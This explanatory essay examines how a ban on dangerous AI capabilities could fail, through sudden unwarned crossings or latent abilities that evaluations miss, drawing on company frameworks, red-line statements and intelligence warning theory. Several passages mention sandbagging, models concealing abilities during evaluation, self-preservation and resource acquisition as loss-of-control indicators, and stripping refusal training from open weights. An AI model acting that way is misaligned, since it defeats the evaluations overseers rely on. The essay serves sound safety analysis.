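# Signs that a ban on dangerous AI capabilities is failing: sudden crossings and latent abilities

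## What a ban on dangerous capabilities assumes

A capability ban forbids developers to build or release AI systems with a named dangerous ability. Typical candidates are systems that could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks unaided, or copy themselves from machine to machine. Much of the ban's appeal is that it leaves most AI development alone. It also depends heavily on measurement, since somebody has to find out what a new system can do early enough to stop. The ban protects what is usually called a red line, a stated limit on what an AI system may do or be able to do that nobody is to cross.

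### Limits on ability, on behaviour and on use

Limiting what an AI system may be able to do is different from limiting what it may do, and the difference matters a good deal for testing. A limit on use applies to people. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the example of a prohibition on mass surveillance in public spaces, which applies even where the software is capable of it. A limit on behaviour applies to what the system itself does. For example, an AI agent must never track the neighbours, even if its owner tells it to. A limit on ability goes further than either, because a model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack breaks it even while idle, and even if the model would refuse every request to attack.

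Enforcement also differs between limits on use, behaviour and ability. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his co-authors expect penalties after the fact for people who misuse a system, and at least some design requirements before release where the system's own behaviour is the problem. A limit on ability is meant to take effect before anyone has used the ability, so almost all of its enforcement has to happen by then.

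The clearest limits on ability are in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and Western countries. Three of the statement's five red lines begin "No AI system should be able to". They cover a system copying or improving itself without human approval and help, carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss, and consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines. The line on power-seeking limits behaviour (no system "should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence"). The line on weapons of mass destruction concerns how much a system adds to what people can do, which in practice comes close to a limit on ability.

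The scientists in Beijing also outlined how to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain sizes or levels of ability, and countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules to keep access to global markets. Researchers would develop tests for each line before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing it. Developers would have to show by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof that their systems would not cross the lines.

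The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) distinguishes less strictly between behaviour and ability. The French Center for AI Safety launched it with two partner organisations at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers endorsed no particular line but gave examples of possible limits on uses and behaviours. The uses are delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing without meaningful human control, social scoring and undisclosed impersonation of humans. Several of the limits listed under behaviours actually concern abilities, such as a prohibition on developing systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. This looseness is understandable in a document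 meant to gather signatures, but it matters to a regulator, who can look for behaviour in logs and incident reports but needs a test to find an ability that nobody has used.

A more recent proposal concerns general ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and the limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grew.

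### From a red line to a threshold

A sentence such as "no system should be able to execute a damaging cyberattack" gives an engineer little to measure. Companies therefore use thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's or regulator's rule requires action.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with thresholds based on training computation or on risk. A regulator can count the computation used in training, as the EU does in its AI Act with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. This count is easy to obtain but a poor guide to danger. A regulator can also set a limit on risk itself. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This approach is more principled, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of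 AI reliably enough to use it. Capability tracks danger better than computation does and is easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk estimates to help decide where to set them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two levels in each of three categories of ability. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the Critical level if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

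| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment attached, completes the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
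| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High rating obliges OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it deploys the model, and security controls while it develops it. A Critical rating brings the safeguards forward into development itself. In April 2025, when it issued this version, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough for that level, so the instruction in all three Critical entries is to "halt further development" until it has. (It gave its first Critical rating, to a model called Astra, in September 2026, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records, a few weeks after Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety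 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite of the framework was under way.)

Some red lines have no corresponding capability threshold. The first red line in the Beijing statement is autonomous replication, but OpenAI lists this ability only among its "Research Categories", which it studies without having set High or Critical levels for them.

### How a ban differs from an if-then commitment

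Frameworks like OpenAI's are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has ability X, protection Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until it is. In his main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. A developer who cannot ensure both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

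An if-then commitment specifies a response, Y, for when a model crosses the line. A ban has no such plan, so it has failed once a model crosses. An if-then commitment also works as a ban for as long as nobody can deliver Y. OpenAI's commitment to halt at Critical is of this type, and the forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* includes a halt in its definition of an if-then commitment.

The if-then form appeals because people who expect the dangerous ability next year and people who expect it never to arrive can both agree to it; the second group expects to pay for little more than some testing. Critics object that it lets developers approach the danger at full speed. One of them, in a forum discussion of *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, describes it as racing to the brink in the hope of being able to stop. The same objection applies to a ban unless its line is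 well short of the danger.

### How testers find out what a model can do

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, usually a set of tasks with a score. The ideal evaluation for weapons advice would give determined non-experts some basic equipment and access to the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and check whether they succeed more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that test, so testers estimate the model's ability with proxy tests, which are easier or safer than the dangerous task.

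Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper ranks the possible tests from informative and expensive to cheap and approximate. Volunteers can attempt laboratory work with a pathogen that poses similar difficulties but does not spread between humans. A human expert can play the part of a future AI over chat, which shows where novices get stuck and yields material for quicker tests. In the cheapest tests, the model answers questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good adviser to a weapon-maker, but doing well does not show that it would be one. OpenAI uses automated proxy tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. It combines these with slower "deep dives" such as expert probing and laboratory studies.

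Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, more attempts or further training. Without it, a low score may be due more to a poor test than to a weak model. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can work through a task in many stages instead of answering once. OpenAI's policy is to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, at its highest settings and with the best scaffolds available, and even then to treat the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A score can also overstate a model's ability if the model memorised similar tasks in training.

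Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. Anyone with the weights can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to consider what a capable stranger could turn the model into, which is why OpenAI's framework calls for further training as part of testing such models.

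### Tripwires and limit evals

Three months after his first paper, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, took up the question of which abilities belong in the X position. He calls them tripwires. Companies had published several by then, he notes, with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. He proposes five criteria:

- A plausible account links the ability to harm.
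- Keeping the risk low could require difficult protections. Easy ones need no elaborate commitment, since developers can simply adopt them.
- Without those protections, there is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is concrete enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

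Karnofsky arrives at six candidates this way. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one involving help for novices and the other help for state programmes with moderate resources. Two concern hacking. One is raising a moderately resourced state's operations to the level of the top intelligence services, and the other is dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable security flaws. The last two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky presents the list as a sketch without deep analysis. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose frameworks he discusses, and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

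For anyone designing a ban, his more useful contribution is the limit eval, the hardest test of an ability that testers could in principle run and use within a year or so. In biology, the model would guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as hard as making a weapon. In hacking, mid-level specialists would use the model to attempt top-level attacks on organisations that had agreed to be targets. A loose precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

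Limit evals are the standard for interpreting every test that is easier to run. If any model able to pass the limit eval could also pass an easier test, then failing the easier test is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless outside controlled conditions, but there would be no practical way to find out, and Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility of the ability and act on it. Developers can also act earlier, and his Carnegie Endowment paper describes a "buffer", or safety margin, between the level at which a rule requires action and the level at which the danger begins.

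### The five premises

Together, these pieces form a strategy of drawing a line, testing each new system, and stopping when test results come close to the line. It works only if five things are true.

1. Someone can state the line in terms that a test can check.
2. AI systems approach the line visibly.
3. Tests show what a system can really do.
4. Few actors hold the ability when testers find it.
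5. Someone acts in time.

A ban depends on all five premises. An ability that arrives in one jump breaks premise 2. An ability that testers missed breaks premise 3, and also premise 4 if the model is by then in wide use.

Premise 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks. The OECD website essay, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, recommends marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. It considers this feasible for self-copying, which involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking is much harder, because a system that gathers computing power for a harmless task may look just like one that gathers it for itself. Commenters on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argued even about self-copying, with one pointing out that ordinary evolutionary algorithms contain self-replicating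 entities. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum concede that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows. Company thresholds are also hard to define. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critic calls the High level for hacking "pretty vague". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, has the opposite worry, that a framework confined to named and measurable dangers leaves out all the others. Both criticisms can be right, because making a list of dangers more precise usually means leaving some out.

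The case for premise 2 depends on steady progress. A safety margin helps only if some system falls within it before another passes it, and a company can plan its protections for "N years" from now, as Karnofsky suggests, only if progress is regular enough to forecast. He is not fully confident that it is. He opens the Carnegie Endowment paper by warning of "fast and hard-to-predict changes" and recommends limit evals partly as a backstop in case abilities advance rapidly.

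On premise 3, OpenAI already concedes with its "lower bound" that a test can establish that a model has an ability, but never quite that it lacks one. OpenAI also lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in tests than in real conditions, among the problems it is still researching. The deception line in the Beijing statement guards against much the same thing, but a system good enough at deception to cross that line might also pass the test for it. For the limits it proposed in November 2026, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports.

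Premise 4 concerns how many actors have the ability. If only one company has it, that company can end the danger by stopping, but its halt removes little of the danger if a thief has the weights, the weights are public, or three competitors have reached the same level. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the rival. This is a reasonable rule for a company that manages risk, but a ban has no equivalent because there is little left to forbid once the ability is widely available.

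A ban also needs someone to act when a line is crossed. Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. Disputes over wording can also delay action. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that when safety experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had skipped a required safeguard, the company replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. Among states, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* envisages a treaty, national regulators and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree, but they accepted a commenter's point that the convention lacks proper verification and that the Soviet Union violated it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*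 argues that development should stop now because AI models have already done, or nearly done, things that a cautious person in 2020 would have named as grounds for a pause, such as behaving deceptively. But those commitments are imaginary and were written afterwards, so they are weak evidence of how a company or government would treat a line it had put in writing.

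## Two signs of failure and how to tell them apart

If a capability ban fails because somebody ran it badly, we learn little about whether a better-run ban would work. Two signs would count against the strategy itself. In the first, a system crosses a red line with too little warning for anyone to act. In the second, an ability turns out to have been present, untested, in many systems already in use. The two need different repairs, but they are hard to tell apart when first discovered.

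### Definitions

Three dates matter. The date of first warning is when a test result first reaches a level that developers and regulators had agreed to treat as a warning. The date of crossing is when some system first has the forbidden ability, whether or not anyone knows. The date of detection is when somebody shows that a system has it. Warning time runs from the first warning to the crossing, and detection delay runs from the crossing to the detection. Two other quantities also matter: the response time, which is how long developers or governments need to act on a warning, and the number of systems that have the ability at detection.

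An unwarned crossing is one for which the warning time was shorter than the response time:

date of crossing − date of first warning < response time

So a crossing can be "unwarned" even if a warning came. If a government needs nine months to bring in an emergency rule, and the first warning reading comes three months before the crossing, the warning was accurate but came six months too late. The definition therefore depends on institutions as well as technology. At the same rate of progress, a regulator that could halt a training run within a week would have plenty of time.

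A latent capability is an ability that an existing model does not show in standard tests but does show after elicitation that takes few resources compared with training. It becomes a sign of failure when it goes undetected for a long time and many parties have it. For a ban, what counts as "many" depends on whether a small group could still agree to remove the ability, since no particular number separates few from many. Three companies that run their models only on their own computers could withdraw them. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so one such model is enough to meet the condition. By the same reasoning, a delay in detection is long if it gave other developers time to release systems with the same ability.

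A sudden crossing that comes without warning is evidence against premise 2, that the approach to a dangerous capability is visible. A latent capability that is widely held is evidence against premise 3, that tests are accurate, and premise 4, that few hold the capability.

The two definitions overlap. If a model crosses a line in April of one year and nobody notices until a researcher tries a new scaffold in October of the next, the first warning and the detection fall on the same day, eighteen months after the crossing. The warning time is minus eighteen months, which is shorter than any response time, so this is formally an unwarned crossing too. But the ability may have grown slowly and steadily for years, and a better test would have shown it. An unwarned crossing is therefore evidence against premise 2 only once somebody has ruled out inadequate tests as the cause.

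### The older-model check

When a dangerous capability is discovered, nobody knows when models first crossed the threshold. People know only that a certain model did something alarming in a certain set-up, and usually both are new. For example, a laboratory might finish a model, build new tasks and a better scaffold for it, and get a result that no earlier report had led anyone to expect. Either the new model or the new test could explain the surprise.

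Testers can find out by running older models in the new set-up, with the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, going back release by release until the models stop succeeding. If last year's models also succeed, the ability was latent, but if they all fail, it is probably new. It also helps to run the new model in the old set-up, because if it succeeds there, it did not need the better elicitation.

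This experiment also provides most of the information the definitions require. The crossing happened no later than the release date of the oldest model that succeeds, so that date gives a minimum detection delay. The number of models that succeed is a minimum for the number of holders. Much of the dispute over the findings of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is of this type.

The check is less clear-cut in practice because a scaffold does not help every model equally. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared several models under different scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general-purpose AI assistants. The effect of the scaffold varied from model to model and even changed direction between easier and harder tasks. Some of the differences were about as large as the gap of roughly 30 percentage points that Pimpale and colleagues had measured between weak and strong elicitation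 of a single model. On this evidence, a comparison of two models under two different scaffolds was "close to uninterpretable". That is a good reason to hold the set-up constant, but a constant set-up can also mislead. Engineers usually tune a scaffold to the newest model, and an older one may fail because the tools do not suit it.

A success by an older model is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure. Before concluding that an ability is new, testers should give each older model a fair attempt with a scaffold adapted to it. The same experiments give little support for expecting this to matter less with each generation. The evidence on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds was mixed, and among Anthropic's models the gap grew on harder tasks.

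An older model's success can also mislead. If the model has web access, it may find a solution published after its release, and the test then measures what is on the internet today. If the model needs extensive training before it succeeds, testers may have created the ability instead of revealing it. The definition of a latent capability excludes this second case by requiring that elicitation take few resources compared with training.

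A small experiment in a harmless domain follows similar logic. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) examined why GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at holding back unwanted advice in supportive conversations. The skill might have disappeared in training, or the model might still have had it but not used it by default. The researchers re-ran 30 scenarios with one change, an added instruction to reflect and validate and not to advise unless asked. The restraint came back. A single sentence could hardly have restored a skill the model had lost. Two more AI judges, neither from the first judge's developer, scored the conversations again and confirmed the direction of the result. The researchers claimed only that the model suppressed the ability by default and that an instruction could recover it. They could not test from outside whether training had caused the suppression.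 An outsider who ran the older-model check on a dangerous ability would likewise be able to show that a model had the ability, but not how it got there.

### Four combinations, and a failure of another kind

Crossing the two distinctions, warned or unwarned and few or many holders, gives four cases.

| | Few holders at detection | Many holders at detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Warned** | Developers had time to stop. If the crossing happened anyway, somebody failed to act (premise 5). | Developers had time to stop, and the ability spread as well. The failure to act (premise 5) has also cost the ban its small number of holders (premise 4). |
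| **Unwarned** | A sudden jump, if older models fail the new test (premise 2). The holder can still withdraw the system. | A widely held latent capability, if older models pass the new test (premises 3 and 4). Withdrawal is no longer practical. |

The lower row depends on the older-model check, and mixed results are possible. One company might find that its previous model, which nobody else has, had the dangerous ability all along. The tests missed it, but the company can still withdraw the model. Or several developers might make the same jump within a few weeks of each other, making the ability both new and widespread. This would be the worst case for a ban, because better testing of the earlier models would not have helped.

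The upper row contains a third failure, a crossing that people saw coming and ignored. Suppose the tests gave a warning a year ahead, everybody concerned read the report, and the company went on training. If there are few holders, this counts only against premise 5, that someone acts in time. It is mild evidence for premises 2 and 3, since the approach was visible and the tests detected it. A developer that moves the line as its models approach it is another case of this failure.

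Scholars of intelligence have long studied this problem, which they call the warning-response gap. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) distinguishes three places where a warning can fail: the analysis of the threat, the warning's passage through an organisation, and its reception by decision-makers. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders received warnings but hesitated to mobilise because it would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Ikani argues that calling such an episode an intelligence failure leads people to reform the wrong department. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to spend more on evaluations after a company had ignored the ones it already had.

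People seldom ignore a warning openly. They are more likely to explain it away, which can make the third failure look like a failure of testing.

### A model of how tests fail

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the testing side of this problem mathematically. They place all dangerous abilities on one scale, from harmless to worst, and suppose that each test targets one level on it. A system has a true level of danger, which nobody can observe. They assume there are no false alarms, so tests above that level always fail, while tests at or below it may succeed or miss. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeded, so it is always a lower bound on the true level.

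How low it is likely to be depends on the sensitivity of the tests, written r(u) for tests aimed at level u. The probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some level y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y up to the true level.

The estimate stays at or below y only if every test between y and the true level misses. This is less likely the more sensitive those tests are and the further the system has moved beyond y. If y is the red line, F(y) is the chance that a system has crossed it unnoticed.

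To illustrate, the researchers use a scale from 0 to 10 with the red line at 5, and let the true level rise by one unit each period. They compare good tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. Then they repeat the exercise assuming that few tests exist for levels above 6, so sensitivity there drops to 0.1.

| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay if testers do notice |
|---|---|---|
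| Good at every level | Close to zero | 0.5 periods |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| Good up to 6, sparse above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weak up to 6, sparse above | 40% | 1.27 periods |

The formula reproduces the last row. The weak tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 over the one unit between 5 and 6, and the sparse tests have a sensitivity of 0.1 over the four units between 6 and 10, so the chance of a miss is exp(−0.5 − 0.4), or about 41%. The shorter average delay in that row is not reassuring, because it leaves out the 40% of cases in which the testers never notice the crossing. If the line is moved up to where tests are sparse, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%, even for the laboratory with good tests lower down.

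Bova and colleagues describe two ways testing can fail. The estimate can be biased, staying well below the true level, or the crossing can be detected late. These correspond closely to the two signs. Before the true level reaches the line, bias reduces warning time. Suppose a rule requires action at level 2, which leaves a safety margin of three units, or three periods, before the line at 5. With the weak tests, the estimate reaches 2 about two periods late on average, leaving the developer one period to respond. After the crossing, insensitive tests lengthen the detection delay, during which other developers can build the same thing.

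The model also shows how a fault in the tests can look like a jump in ability. In one variation, the researchers reverse the pattern, so that tests are sparse up to level 6 and plentiful beyond it. The true level still climbs by one unit per period, but the estimate hardly moves for a long time, then shoots up as soon as systems enter the well-tested range. Anyone who saw only the estimates would report a sudden leap. In a similar scenario the paper describes for policymakers, new tests suddenly indicate much faster growth in several dangerous abilities. The researchers infer that either growth has reached a real turning point or earlier test results were too low. They recommend follow-up testing because new information is most valuable at that moment. They don't specify what the follow-up should be, but running the new tests on older models would be an obvious choice.

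The numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues tried to apply the model to published evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that nobody can yet estimate sensitivity from such results. The model also assumes that danger lies on one scale and that tests never produce false alarms, and neither is true in practice. The second assumption matters for the third failure because it rules out one of the barriers to good testing that they list, "motivated reasoning", in which a team under deadline pressure dismisses an early warning as a false alarm and then works mainly on justifying the dismissal.

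### What it takes to refute a strategy

People who adopt a strategy rely on predictions that can fail, even though the strategy itself is a plan and can't be true or false as a theory can. A capability ban relies roughly on the prediction that a test on an agreed list will give a warning reading at least nine months before any system crosses the line.

A crossing that comes without the reading suggests, but does not prove, that the strategy does not work. Every prediction depends on more than one claim, so when a prediction fails, any of the supporting assumptions may be wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The standard examples come from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed an undiscovered planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune.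 They tried the same explanation when Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, and named the missing planet Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist and the error was in Newton's theory.

Defenders of a ban will have plenty of ways to explain an apparent failure without giving up the strategy, much as astronomers explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune, without giving up Newton's theory. They might say that the company skimped on elicitation, that the test list was out of date, or that there was a warning reading but the committee had not met. Any of these may be right, and a strategy is no use if people abandon it at the first disappointment. The Neptune explanation was respectable because it predicted where the planet would be, so astronomers could look for it. "The tests were bad" can be respectable in the same way, because it implies that older models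 will succeed with better elicitation, which somebody can check. If they do succeed, premise 2 survives, but premise 3 fails, and perhaps premise 4 does too. If they fail after a fair trial, defenders can no longer blame the tests.

The other protection is to set the signals before anyone knows which answer they will want. Bova and colleagues recommend doing this during a calm period, when abilities are growing slowly and are well short of any threshold. Testers would register new tests near the threshold, along with the results they would expect if current estimates are accurate and if they are too low. A registration for a ban would also need to name the response time, the models testers will retest, and who decides whether a reading counts as a warning.

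Existing company rules only partly specify their capability thresholds. Anthropic's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines a capability threshold as a "prespecified level" of ability, but the paper gives the framework a score of only 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. It found one threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, quite precise, but found no indication of how the company would measure it. The other thresholds had no numbers.

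*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives an example of a more exact rule, for AI that speeds up a company's own AI research. The company has crossed the threshold if its models are improving at five times the baseline rate or faster, measured over at least three months. If the baseline is one point a month on some index of ability, and a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor from four months earlier, the rate is five points a month and the company has crossed the threshold.

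Writing the rule down exposed a loophole. If the company releases a model every two months, each 10 points better than the last, it is improving just as fast, but the rule never applies because no two consecutive releases are three months apart. The paper therefore adds a version that compares each model with one released at least three months earlier. It is much better to find such a loophole while drafting the rule than in an argument with a company that has just benefited from it. Even the improved rule cannot detect an acceleration until it has lasted three months, which reduces the warning time by the same amount.

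A single surprise will rarely settle whether the strategy is workable, but Bayes' theorem shows how far it should shift an observer's confidence. Suppose an observer thinks the strategy is equally likely to be workable or unworkable, and a certain signal, such as an unwarned crossing that survives the older-model check, has a probability of 0.2 if the strategy is workable and 0.6 if it is not. All these figures are invented. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the strategy is workable in 50, and the signal appears in 10 of those. It is unworkable in the other 50, and the signal appears in 30 of those. The strategy is therefore workable in 10 of the 40 cases with a signal, so the observer's confidence should fall from 50% to 25%.

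Somebody who began at 90% would fall only to 75%, which is one reason reasonable people can see the same event and still disagree. A second signal of equal strength would take the first observer from 25% to 10%, provided it was independent of the first signal. Two surprises from the same faulty set of tests should count as closer to one. If the signal fails to appear over a period when it could easily have appeared, confidence should rise, here from 50% to about 67%. That assumes people were looking, because a latent capability produces no signal while nobody tries the better elicitation method.

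A defender who says after the event that such surprises were to be expected even under a sound strategy is raising the probability of a surprise under that strategy above 0.2. If that probability is 0.5, the same signal lowers confidence in the strategy only from 50% to about 45%. The defender may be right, but should have said so beforehand.

### Indications and warning

Intelligence services faced a version of this problem during the Cold War, when they had to judge from scraps of evidence whether an attack was coming. They used a method called indications and warning, which Grabo (2002) describes in *Anticipating Surprise*. She worked as an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and wrote the original, classified text in the early 1970s. An indicator is a step that an adversary would be expected to take before attacking, such as calling up reservists, and an indication is evidence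 that the adversary is taking such a step. Analysts list the indicators in advance so that they know what to watch for, but they must still judge how strongly the indications together suggest an attack.

Grabo also distinguishes strategic warning, which may come weeks or months before an attack, from tactical warning, which comes when forces are already moving towards the target. A capability ban needs strategic warning. A crossing is unwarned if the only warning was tactical or if there was none. Ikani takes up a related idea from the political scientist James Wirtz, that a warning loses its value after some critical point because defences take time to mobilise. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when it may already have been too late to act effectively. For a ban, the critical point is the date of crossing minus the response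 time.

Grabo observes that new indications often dry up in the last ten days or two weeks before an attack, because the preparations are complete, and that analysts who follow only the latest news may conclude that the danger has passed. A run of flat test scores may mislead in the same way. She also insists that an old indication still matters when an analyst learns of it late, because it may show that preparations went much further than anyone thought. Similarly, discovering that a two-year-old model had a dangerous ability changes the estimate of what every model released since can do.

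She is less encouraging about whether a warning can be proved. A warning, in her account, is a hypothesis that can be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late". A correct warning can also look wrong, since an enemy who sees that the defenders are ready may call off the attack. A ban would have the same problem. If a company stops because of a warning reading and nothing terrible follows, some critics will say the reading was a false alarm.

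AI testers can run a new test on an old model if its developer has kept it, whereas analysts could not rerun 1941 with better instruments. But testers have a harder time knowing what to look for. An army has to move troops, fuel and ammunition before it can invade, so analysts know roughly what belongs on their list of warning signs. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps a model must go through before it can, say, take over a hardened network.

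Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt the method to a related danger, AI systems escaping human control. They name seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and define warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level 4, there is measurable harm, evidence of strategic concealment, and three or more indicators in a single case. The purpose is to script responses before a level is reached. They judge that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments or products.

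The indicators that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list are mostly things that systems do, so they suit a limit on behaviour better than a limit on ability, since an unused ability doesn't show up in logs. However, their indicators of deception include models deliberately concealing their abilities during evaluation. A sign of this would be a reason to distrust every low score the same model had received.

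## Why a capability can appear without warning

A crossing can come without warning even if AI systems improve at a steady rate, because regulators judge skill by test results, which can stay near zero for years and then climb within a few months. In other cases, the skill itself starts to improve faster. Several of the causes below can act on the same capability at once.

### Tasks in which every step must succeed

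Most of the tasks that red lines cover take many steps. To take over a company's network, for example, an attacker must find a way in, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and stay unnoticed, and one mistake can end the attempt. Suppose such a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then p^50.

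| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 80% |
| 99% | 60.5% | Nearly 100% |

Reliability per step rises by only nine percentage points from the first row to the last, but the model goes from almost never finishing to finishing more than half the time. Testers who gave the 90% model 20 attempts would probably record no successes, just as they would with a model that had no ability.

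What testers choose to measure therefore affects the warning time. Suppose the failure rate per step halves every six months and the red line is a 50% chance of completing the task. If regulators have agreed to treat a 10% completion rate as the warning, they get about ten months, barely enough for a government that needs nine months to act. If the agreed warning is 90% reliability per step, they get about 17 months at the same rate of progress.

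Real tasks don't fit the formula exactly. Failures tend to cluster because some targets are easy and others hopeless, so the average completion rate starts to rise earlier and climbs more gradually. Many mistakes are also recoverable. If an agent detects a failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, the reliability of each step rises from 90% to 99%, and the completion rate rises from 0.5% to 60.5% without any change to the model. A better scaffold can produce a jump on its own, which is another reason to run older models in the new scaffold before calling an ability new.

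### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known evidence for sudden jumps comes from language models built between 2020 and 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 floating-point operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10^23, so even a developer who knew where one family had jumped could not have used that to predict where another would.

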